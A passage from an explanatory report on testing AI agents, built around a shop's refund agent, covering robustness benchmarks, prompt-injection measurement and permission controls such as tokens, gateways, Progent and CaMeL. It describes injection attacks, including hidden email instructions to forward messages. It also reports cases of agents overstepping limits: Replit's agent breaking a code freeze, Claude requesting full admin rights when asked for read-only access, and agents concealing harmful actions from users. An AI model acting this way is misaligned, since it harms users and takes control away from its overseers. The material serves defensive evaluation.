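The Princeton study found that most of its 15 models handled faults and format changes well, scoring close to 1 on τ-bench's airline tasks and high on GAIA's general-assistant tasks. The models differed much more in how well they handled rephrasing. Most recent ones coped with it on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's tools allow only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does little harm. On GAIA, the same misreading can start an entirely different web search. The refund agent has only three tools, so it is closer to the airline case.

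*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) also found that two older models were sensitive to changes in wording, such as paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-request corrections. The models were tested on 20 tasks in areas such as travel booking and customer support, and the success rate of one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. The paper ranks rate limits (a service's refusal to accept more calls for a while) as the most damaging fault, but the evidence for that ranking is weak because each fault type had only 80 runs, of which between 75 and 79 succeeded.

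Zhu and colleagues distinguished explicit faults, such as an error message, from silent ones, where the tool returns a plausible but wrong result. They also distinguished temporary faults from permanent ones. The table shows the average share of faults that nine models recovered from when their instructions included a warning that tools might fail.

| | Visible error | Silent wrong result |
|---|---|---|
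| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

Averaged over temporary and permanent faults, recovery was 37 percentage points lower when the fault was silent than when it was visible. With a temporary visible error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks without the warning and 75.5% with it, close to the 77% it achieved without faults. The shop could add a similar warning in a few lines of text. But Zhu and colleagues used theirs only in the perturbed runs, so the shop would have to repeat its baseline with the warning to see whether it makes the agent distrust correct results.

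Other studies also found that agents handle silent errors poorly. Zheng and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.979 without perturbations. It fell to 0.918 with altered tool descriptions, 0.773 with altered requests, 0.688 with runtime faults and 0.455 with altered results. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with faulty tools. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. They usually failed by confidently using a wrong result rather than by crashing.

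Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed a perturbed task that it had completed without the perturbation. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. It did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that someone had altered its inputs.

The study also covers newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its baseline score on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work such as banking and law, and 12.6% on Toolathlon, which uses everyday software. The average losses across ten models were 21.8% and 26.4%. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on a general capability index, yet Pro lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and Flash lost 46.6%. Each baseline score comes from 25 tasks run once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two DeepSeek models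 is unlikely to be noise alone.

### Why the rankings disagree

The studies disagree about which perturbations do the most damage:

| Study | Least damaging | Most damaging | Relevant feature of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Faults, format changes | Rephrased requests | The harness absorbs most faults |
| Zhou and colleagues | Typos and rephrasing | Misleading tool names and descriptions | Mostly small models; one request per task |
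| Zheng and colleagues | Altered tool descriptions | Altered results | One tool call; some answers hard to recover |
| Xu and colleagues, APEX-Agents | Differences are small | Altered procedures | Long tasks governed by documents |
| Xu and colleagues, Toolathlon | Most other changes | Details missing from the request | The agent has to ask for the details |
| Zhu and colleagues | Temporary visible errors | Silent, permanent errors | Long chains of tool calls |

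Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use similar names for different perturbations. A "changed request" in the Princeton study keeps every fact and alters only the style. The most damaging version in Xu and colleagues' study removes a fact, so it measures whether the agent asks a question. In the Princeton study's mix of faults, 90% are explicit errors such as timeouts, which are the easiest kind to notice. Zhou and colleagues used explicit errors too, but every one reached the agent, and accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points. They tested mostly models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so a stronger model might lose less accuracy.

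Whether the agent can see a fault explains some of the remaining pattern. Hunyuan-3-High's success rate fell by 21 points when Xu and colleagues falsified a tool's description, but by only about 5 points when they removed a tool or added a fake one. These groups contained only 19 to 23 cases each. A false description causes no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to check. Visibility doesn't explain everything, since agents in Zhu and colleagues' study recovered from only 38% of the permanent errors they could see.

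Zheng and colleagues score agents against one fixed answer, even when they have removed evidence from the tool's reply. An agent that reports it can't determine the answer therefore fails, although the shop would want that response before a payment.

A shop therefore can't rely on a benchmark's ranking. It should choose which faults to test by severity, as it does for other rare failures. For example, an out-of-date order record that omits an earlier refund should get more test runs than a timeout on the email tool.

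### From simulated faults to live ones

Most of these benchmarks use simulated tools, because live services change between runs and would make scores impossible to compare. The trade-off, which *MultiVerse* acknowledges, is that its simulated services never have outages, exhausted quotas or connection failures by default, so its scores don't cover recovery from them.

A simulation can also misrepresent the faults it does include. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes tests on a real file system, a real database and a local web server. It argues that simulated tools can't produce the necessary faults, or a true state to check answers against, if their error messages are fixed and their writes change nothing. For example, a simulated payment tool that never takes a payment when it fails can't show whether an agent would pay twice after a timeout. The study also supports grading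 agents by results, because two AI judges agreed much better on whether an answer matched the true state (0.91, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) than on how to classify the agent's behaviour (0.58).

Zheng and colleagues expect their general findings to carry over to live services, especially the finding that success without perturbations doesn't predict robustness. They don't expect their absolute success rates to carry over, because live services add logins, rate limits and lasting side effects. This expectation is reasonable but is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same agent's failures in simulation and in live use. Zhou and colleagues tie each of their 22 perturbations to a reported software fault or a published study, which shows that the problems are real but not how often a particular shop will encounter them.

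As a compromise, Mazumder and Lia's software records the replies of an agent's real tools, then runs the agent again with one reply altered. Calls that match the recording get the recorded reply, and new calls go to the live tools once the agent departs from its earlier path. The shop could do this with a copy of its order database and a payment account that moves no real money. After launch, it could compare the faults it simulated with those in its logs.

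### When developers train on the list

A perturbation on a public list soon stops being out of distribution, because developers add it to their models' training data. A high score may then reflect practice on that kind of change.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much training on some kinds of perturbation helps a model handle another kind. They trained a small 3-billion-parameter model on perturbed examples and compared it with the same model trained on clean ones. The model trained on clean examples reached 18.8% accuracy when tool names and descriptions were misleading. Training on other kinds of perturbation raised accuracy to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that also included misleading names and descriptions raised it to 30.3%. Only about a third of the improvement, 4.2 of 11.5 points, came without training on misleading names and descriptions.

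The results for runtime errors were more encouraging. A model trained on perturbed requests and tool descriptions, but not on runtime errors, lost 23.1 points to them instead of 31.5. It gave up less often after an error and retried more. Retrying helps after a failed lookup but is dangerous after a payment that may have gone through, so the shop should test the two cases separately.

Training on common faults is still worthwhile, because customers benefit when an agent handles a typo or a timeout correctly. But a good score on a public list of faults is much weaker evidence about unexpected faults than about the listed ones. To test how the agent handles unexpected faults, the shop can write its own perturbations from support tickets and error logs and keep them out of anything it publishes or sends to the supplier as examples. If the agent keeps 98% of its baseline accuracy on the public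 perturbations but only 85% on comparable private ones, the shop should plan for 85%.

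## Testing robustness to attack

The faults in those tests were accidental. An attacker picks whichever change does the most damage, watches how the agent responds and tries again. Good results with typos and timeouts are therefore weak evidence of how well the agent will withstand an attack.

### Why agents are open to prompt injection

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. For the refund agent, the sequence contains the shop's policy, the customer's message and the order record that the look-up tool returned. The harness marks where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize the shop's instructions over anything a tool returns. But training gives the model only a tendency to do so, and nothing in the software prevents a sentence in an order record from changing what the model does next.

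Conventional programs can keep instructions and data apart. A database, for example, can store whatever a customer types in the name field without running it as a command. But an agent has to interpret what it reads, because a customer's message contains facts it needs and requests it should consider. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

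Prompt injection exploits this. In the example in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as well as summarizing the inbox. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Every tool that returns outside text gives an attacker another way in. The refund agent, for example, reads customers' messages and the delivery notes that buyers type at checkout.

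### What a test has to specify

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as the test defines it. Two testers can get very different rates for the same agent if they assume different attackers or count success differently.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which people tried to mislead agents for prize money. Each attacker controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. Attackers could read the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to make the agent take, which is more than real attackers usually know. The attacks were adaptive because competitors saw each result immediately and could adjust their next attempt, whereas a fixed test uses a list of attacks written in advance.

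In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second check, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of harmful actions passed the second check, so its published rate of 0.5% implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The shop should count every wrong refund, because each one costs it the same amount whether or not the agent's email mentions it.

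The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions, because competitors could try an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

A test also has to measure how much ordinary work the agent still does, because an agent that rejects every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The tester should run the ordinary tasks with clean material and again with attack text planted in it, and report how often the agent completes them in each condition.

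Before testing the refund agent, the shop might set these rules. The attacker is a customer who can send messages and fill in delivery notes, and who sees only the agent's emails. The attacker gets 25 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and may change approach after each reply. An attempt succeeds if the payment account shows a refund that the policy doesn't allow, or if an email reveals another customer's details. The agent must still complete its 50 ordinary tasks about as well as before.

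### Success per attempt and over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so testers report two rates:

- the rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts;
- ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

ASR@k is the same calculation as pass@k, with the attacker's successes in place of the agent's. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, then

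ASR@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attack attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% over 10 attempts, about 39% over 100 (1 − 0.995^100), and above 99% over 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose attackers succeed in 5 of the 1,000 attempts on the refund agent, a rate of 0.5%. If the five successes fall in five different scenarios, ASR@25 is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%, close to the 11.8% that the formula gives. If all five fall in one scenario, ASR@25 is 2.5%, and further attempts might barely raise it, because the agent may handle the other 39 scenarios well. The shop would still have a serious problem, since an attacker who found the weak scenario would succeed in about one attempt in five.

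Measured success rates show this kind of clustering. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. In the competition, attackers made about 12,000 attempts on the same model but never succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread across scenarios, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack.

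Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who finds an approach that works can reuse it, so later attempts may succeed more often. In the competition, the success rate stayed roughly constant for most models, but for several it rose at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that competitors had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. The formula can therefore give too high or too low a figure, so a tester who wants to know the rate over 25 attempts should measure it directly by making 25 attempts.

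### What the public competition found

The competition's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, and some attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that call business tools (4.8%), as the refund agent does, than against programming agents (2.5%). Newer versions have since replaced most of these models, so the general findings are more useful than the individual scores.

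Model family mattered more than capability in how well models resisted attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31, not statistically significant) between attack success and scores on a test of difficult science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The Claude and GPT families both had low rates. Within the Claude family, the more capable models also resisted better, with rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link with capability, but a shop can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

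The researchers are only partly right to describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. The attackers did have more information than real ones usually do, but the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes. A skilled attacker with less information might still do better than the average competitor.

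### Changing the attacker's goal

A test can include thousands of attacks and still cover only a few attacker goals. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of goal. Some were unrelated to the user's request, such as adding an advertisement to a summary. Others were close to the right answer, with one set aimed at making the result wrong and another at making it harmful. For example, if a user asks an agent to schedule a payment, an unrelated goal is to change the user's password, while a close one is to schedule the payment for the wrong day.

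Every model faced the same attacks, with three attempts per task. The table gives the share of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Wrong result | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
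| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

For three models, the attack success rate rose from about 1% or less to more than 30% when the goal was a wrong result instead of an unrelated one. The rate for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. For every model, a single attempt at a wrong result succeeded more often than three attempts at an unrelated goal.

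Agents that used tools showed the same pattern. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 2.3% to 32.4% and Claude Opus 5's from 1.5% to 7.5%. This comparison is less exact because Gong and colleagues checked for a matching tool call when the goal was close and for a change in the simulated environment when it was unrelated.

Tailoring, as well as the goal, may account for some of the gap. A language model tailored the attacks with closely related goals to each task, while the unrelated attacks for language tasks came from a general list. Experts also checked 150 of the language-task results counted as wrong and agreed that 91% were wrong, so a few attacks counted as successes did no harm. Neither tailoring nor this miscounting seems large enough to explain the rise from 0.4% to 33%.

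The refund agent's test should therefore include attack goals that look like its normal work, such as paying the right customer $80 instead of $50. The payment tool's $100 limit would not stop that overpayment.

### When a failed attack isn't resistance

An attack can fail because the agent did not get far enough in its task to be misled. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 long command-line tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, and planted attacks in the material the agents would read. In 26,220 runs without added defences, the attack success rate averaged 19.6% across models and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

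Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Each run had a spending limit, which this model often reached before finishing. A run that stops early counts as a failed attack even if the agent would have followed the planted instructions a few steps later. The model's results without an attack point to the same problem, since it completed only 62.5% of tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5.4.

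A tester can guard against this by counting the runs that ended early and checking in the trace that the agent read the planted text. Gong and colleagues did part of this in their agent tests by leaving out places the agent never read in a run without an attack.

An agent that completes its ordinary work well can also be vulnerable to attack. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, yet attackers succeeded in 26.3%. It often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out with the rest, so a manager who checked only whether the work was finished would have missed the attack. Attackers succeeded in only 8.4% of runs against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, which might be enough for an attacker who wanted only to disrupt the shop's service.

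The scoring method also changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 3.2% when a language model read the traces, but 11.4% when automatic checks looked for signs of damage, such as altered files, in the same runs. People who reviewed a sample found that the language model tended to miss successful attacks. For the refund agent, checking the payment account is enough to score most cases, but someone still has to read the emails for leaked details.

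### Fixed and adaptive tests

Fixed tests are cheap and repeatable, and they let a company compare two versions of its agent on identical attacks, but they become less useful over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic stopped reporting one older benchmark after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Publishing the attacks would also let developers train on them, as they do with public lists of faults. Dziemian and colleagues publicly released only 95 of the successful attacks and plan to hold new competitions regularly.

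The result of a fixed test also depends on which model its attacks were collected from. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on a weak model will therefore make a strong model look more robust than it is.

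Adaptive tests are closer to what a shop will face, but their results depend on the attacker's skill and persistence. They matter most when a developer adds a defence. Nguyen and colleagues added written warnings about planted instructions to five models' prompts, on tasks where attacks had often succeeded. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. However, they reused the same 20 attacks, and a real attacker would look for new ones that still worked. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that adaptive attackers still succeed against recent models, including some that had done well on public tests.

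A small shop can't run a competition, but it can combine the two kinds of test. It could run a private, fixed set of attacks after every change, and pay someone skilled to attack the complete agent for a few days before launch and after any major update. That person's report should include the time spent and the number of attempts.

### Why developers' own rates are hard to compare

Anthropic tested its own and other developers' models on 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition, which it chose because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. (Independent attempts at 3.1% would have reached about 38%.)

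On these figures, Claude Opus 5 is about ten times as resistant as GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Gong and colleagues' language tasks with unrelated goals, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower rate, 0.4% against 2.4%. The two tests used different attacks, tasks and reasoning settings. Anthropic ran every model with extended reasoning, while Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and set it low for Claude Opus 5.

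Safeguards outside the model also complicate the comparison. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, but it tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Anthropic also says its figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable, because that model was included in the competition that supplied the attacks.

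For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic took the opposite approach and tested the model as its users would encounter it. When a filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead, so the resulting rate measures the two models and the filter together. That rate is useful to someone who buys the whole product, but a company that uses the model in its own harness has to check whether it gets the same filter and fallback model.

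Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A supplier could truthfully advertise any of these numbers, so a buyer should ask which setting, how many attempts and which safeguards a rate refers to.

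Even detailed answers don't replace a test of the shop's own agent. Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had worked in their harness on two commercial programming agents, using the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of the attacks that failed would probably have failed on a second try in the original harness too, but the result is a reason not to apply one harness's attack success rate to another, in either direction.

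### What a low rate supports

If the shop tries 300 different attacks on the refund agent and all of them fail, the rule of three supports a success rate of at most about 1%, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source. A random sample of last month's ordinary requests is a reasonable guide to next month's because the two will mostly be similar, but attackers abandon what fails and look for something the shop didn't try. The test results are therefore evidence that the agent resists those 300 attacks and probably close variants of them, but they don't set an upper limit on the success rate of future attacks.

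The near-target results show how wide that gap can be. Someone who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol only with unrelated goals would have measured 0.4% and missed the 33%. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve this kind of problem once and move on.

A low success rate for attacks is still useful, because common attacks will mostly fail and, if the rate rises after an update, the shop knows that something has got worse. But even at 1% per attempt, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a shop with a public mailbox can't assume there will be fewer. Anthropic advises organisations to ask how much damage a misled agent could do, as well as whether someone can mislead it. The damage the refund agent could do depends on what the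 payment tool allows.

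## Setting permission boundaries and testing that they hold

A $100 limit enforced by the shop's payment tool holds regardless of what the model has read. If the shop writes the limit only into the agent's instructions, the model can break it by not following them, as Replit's agent did with a code freeze it had been told to observe.

The instruction is still useful because an agent told the limit can hand a $150 request to staff immediately, instead of promising the customer a refund that the tool then rejects. But when the shop calculates its largest possible loss, it should count only the limits that software enforces.

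### Principles from computer security

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The refund agent doesn't need to charge cards or change the shop's bank details, but a single key to a payment service may permit both. Agents don't reliably apply this principle themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A separate check stopped it.

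A program can also misuse privileges that it does need. Norm Hardy described an example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user named the billing file in that directory, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

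The refund agent could be misused in the same way. If it can refund any order, a customer who prompts it to refund a stranger's order is using the shop's authority. The remedy is to check each refund against the requester's permissions as well as the agent's.

A study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972 described the software that should make such checks, which engineers call a reference monitor. It has to meet three requirements:

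- It is always invoked. If a second program can reach the payment account with the same key, a check on the agent's payment tool misses some of the refunds.
- It is tamper-proof. An agent that can edit the file containing its refund limit can raise the limit.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A rule that compares an amount with 100 meets this requirement. A language model that judges whether a refund looks reasonable doesn't, because nobody can check how it will respond to every possible input.

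### One refund from request to payment

Suppose a customer logs in and asks for $80 because the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. A well-protected refund goes through five steps:

1. The harness proves the agent's identity to the shop's authorisation server, the program that issues permissions. It uses a credential that belongs to the refund agent alone.
2. The server issues a token, a signed piece of data that states what its holder may do. This token lets the refund agent act for this customer on order 4417, and it expires after ten minutes.
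3. The agent proposes a refund of $80. A gateway, which is a small program in front of the payment service, checks the token, the name of the tool and each argument. The order has to match the token, and the money has to go back to the card that paid. The amount has to be positive, in dollars and no more than $100 when added to earlier refunds on the order.
4. The gateway allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a member of staff. It refuses any call that no rule covers.
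5. If the gateway allows the call, it makes the payment with a key that the agent never sees, and it updates the order's refund total.

If planted text leads the agent to request a refund for order 5102 as well, the call fails at step 3 because the token covers only order 4417. A thief who finds the token in an old log can't use it because it has expired. The agent also can't bypass the gateway because it doesn't have the key to the payment service.

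### Identity and delegated authority

According to NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, people often let an agent log in with their own password, so the services it uses can't tell the agent from the person. Developers also give agents API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. These keys typically give broad access to a service and work for anyone who obtains them. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking them to the person or system that operates it.

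Much of the technology needed to limit an agent's permissions already exists. The OAuth 2.0 standard lets a person give a program access to a service without sharing a password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, such as "read orders" or "issue refunds". Scopes are often too coarse for an agent, because "issue refunds" doesn't specify an amount or an order. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can add these details.

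Another extension, token exchange, lets a program trade one token for another with different rights. If the refund agent asks a fraud-checking agent to look at order 4417, it can obtain a token that lets that agent read the order but not make payments. The new token can name both the customer and the agent acting for them, so the order database can tell them apart. The authorisation server's rules still have to ensure that the new token has no more rights than the old one.

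An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. NIST recommends tying tokens to a secret cryptographic key where theft is a concern, so that someone who steals only the token can't use it.

NIST is also working specifically on agent identity. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how an organisation might identify its agents and how existing standards might need to change. The paper also raises questions about least privilege, proving an agent's authority and revoking keys, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidance on protecting tokens, including how to issue,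 verify and revoke them.

The concept paper proposes a demonstration using commercially available products, followed by a practical guide. In August, NIST was still planning the guide and related resources. Until these are published, organizations can follow NIST's advice on credentials but have to design their own tests.

### Sandboxes, tool policies and data tracking

A token can limit which services an agent uses, but some agents also write and run their own programs. A sandbox confines those programs to selected files and network addresses. This works well against commands nobody anticipated, because the sandbox doesn't need to recognise a command as harmful. However, sandboxes need upkeep because each new capability requires its own configuration, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. They also don't check the content of what an agent sends. *Operationalizing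 CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an attacker can still get it to send out confidential data in a plausible message.

Programmable tool policies are more precise. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments. A rule might allow a refund only for order 4417 and only up to $100. The system applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and it blocks any call that matches no rule.

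Writing rules for every possible task would take too long, so a language model drafts a policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The policy must expand to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts to that name only. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails.

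The model that drafts the changes reads untrusted text, so an attacker might mislead it too. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks this for all possible arguments. Any change that does not pass this check needs approval, as 6% of the proposed changes did in tests.

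*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from. One model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model can read emails and web pages but can't call tools. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with its origin and checks those labels before each tool call. It could, for example, refuse to send a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

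Both designs rely on the user being honest, but the shop's customers may not be. If Progent's model drafted a policy from the message "please refund my $900 order", the policy might well allow a $900 refund. The shop should write the main rules itself and treat the customer's message as untrusted data. Progent supports this with fixed policies, and rules drafted for a single task can't override what those policies forbid.

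### Fewer attacks, but fewer completed tasks

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo's simulated tasks and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to draft the policies, and they approved every proposed expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. They report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

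Most of the attacks that still worked on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks too. But such rules can contain mistakes, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes, and Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

CaMeL's cost in completed tasks is harder to pin down. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without defences, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Later tests found a much larger cost. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on the same 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks:

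| | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 (61%) |
| Tasks completed under attack | 195 of 629 (31%) | 337 of 629 (54%) |
| Successful attacks | 0 | at least 20 |

The adaptation may have reduced these scores, and *SecureClaw* presents a competing system. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also proposes an alternative, found the same trade-off when it ran CaMeL with and without its policy checks. CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on, but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5.

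Two other attacks in that study show why separating the models isn't enough without policy checks. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model never saw the file, but it wrote a program that took each instruction from the file and called the matching tool, so anyone who controlled the file could control the agent.

### Why single calls are the wrong unit

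A limit on each call can leave the total unlimited. Suppose the payment tool rejects any single refund above $100 but doesn't track earlier ones. An agent could then refund $99 eleven times on one order, for a total of $1,089, without exceeding the limit on any call.

The gateway avoids this by keeping a total for each order. After the first $99, only $1 remains, so it refuses the second payment. It has to check and update the total in a single operation. Otherwise two $60 refunds arriving at the same moment could both pass, because the total would still be zero when the gateway checked each one. A customer with eleven orders could still collect $99 on each, so the shop also needs a limit per customer and one per day.

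Progent's published rules refer only to the arguments of the current call, so they can't add up earlier refunds. Progent's language model could propose a lower limit after each payment, but the total would then be safe only if the model did this every time. For money, a simple counter in the gateway is safer.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines the wider property that the shop needs. An action is admissible if it passes every applicable check, including those on identity, role, data, tools, budget, human approval and records. A path is the sequence of actions in a run, and it is admissible if every action in it is. An agent is "reliably capable" of a task if at least one admissible path reaches the goal. This use of "reliable" is wider than consistency over repeated runs, and the definition doesn't measure how often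 the agent finds such a path.

The budget and the approvals can change after each action, so the software has to repeat its checks at every step. In the $99 example, the path stops being admissible at the second refund.

The paper also defines how to combine two policies. If policy 1 allows the tools *T*₁ and a budget *B*₁, and policy 2 allows *T*₂ and *B*₂, then the combination allows

tools = *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂

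budget = min(*B*₁, *B*₂)

When two policies apply to an agent, it can use only the tools that both allow and spend only the smaller budget. It must get human approval if either policy requires it and keep every record that either requires. For example, a shop's general policy might allow refunds up to $100 without approval, while its policy for new customers allows up to $60 with approval. A new customer's refund then has a limit of $60 and needs approval. Tripathi and colleagues prove that combining policies this way never loosens either one and adds no restrictions beyond those in the two policies.

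The same idea applies when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent must never receive more tools, more data or a larger budget than the first. The shop also needs a limit on combined spending, because this condition only compares each delegated budget with the caller's. An agent with $100 could give $100 to each of ten helpers, and every budget would pass. The gateway should therefore deduct all their payments from one shared total.

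In the paper's evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8% of actions that violated a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. About one violation in 19 still got through, although the mathematics guarantees that the check enforces its rules. The guarantee assumes that the check receives correct facts:

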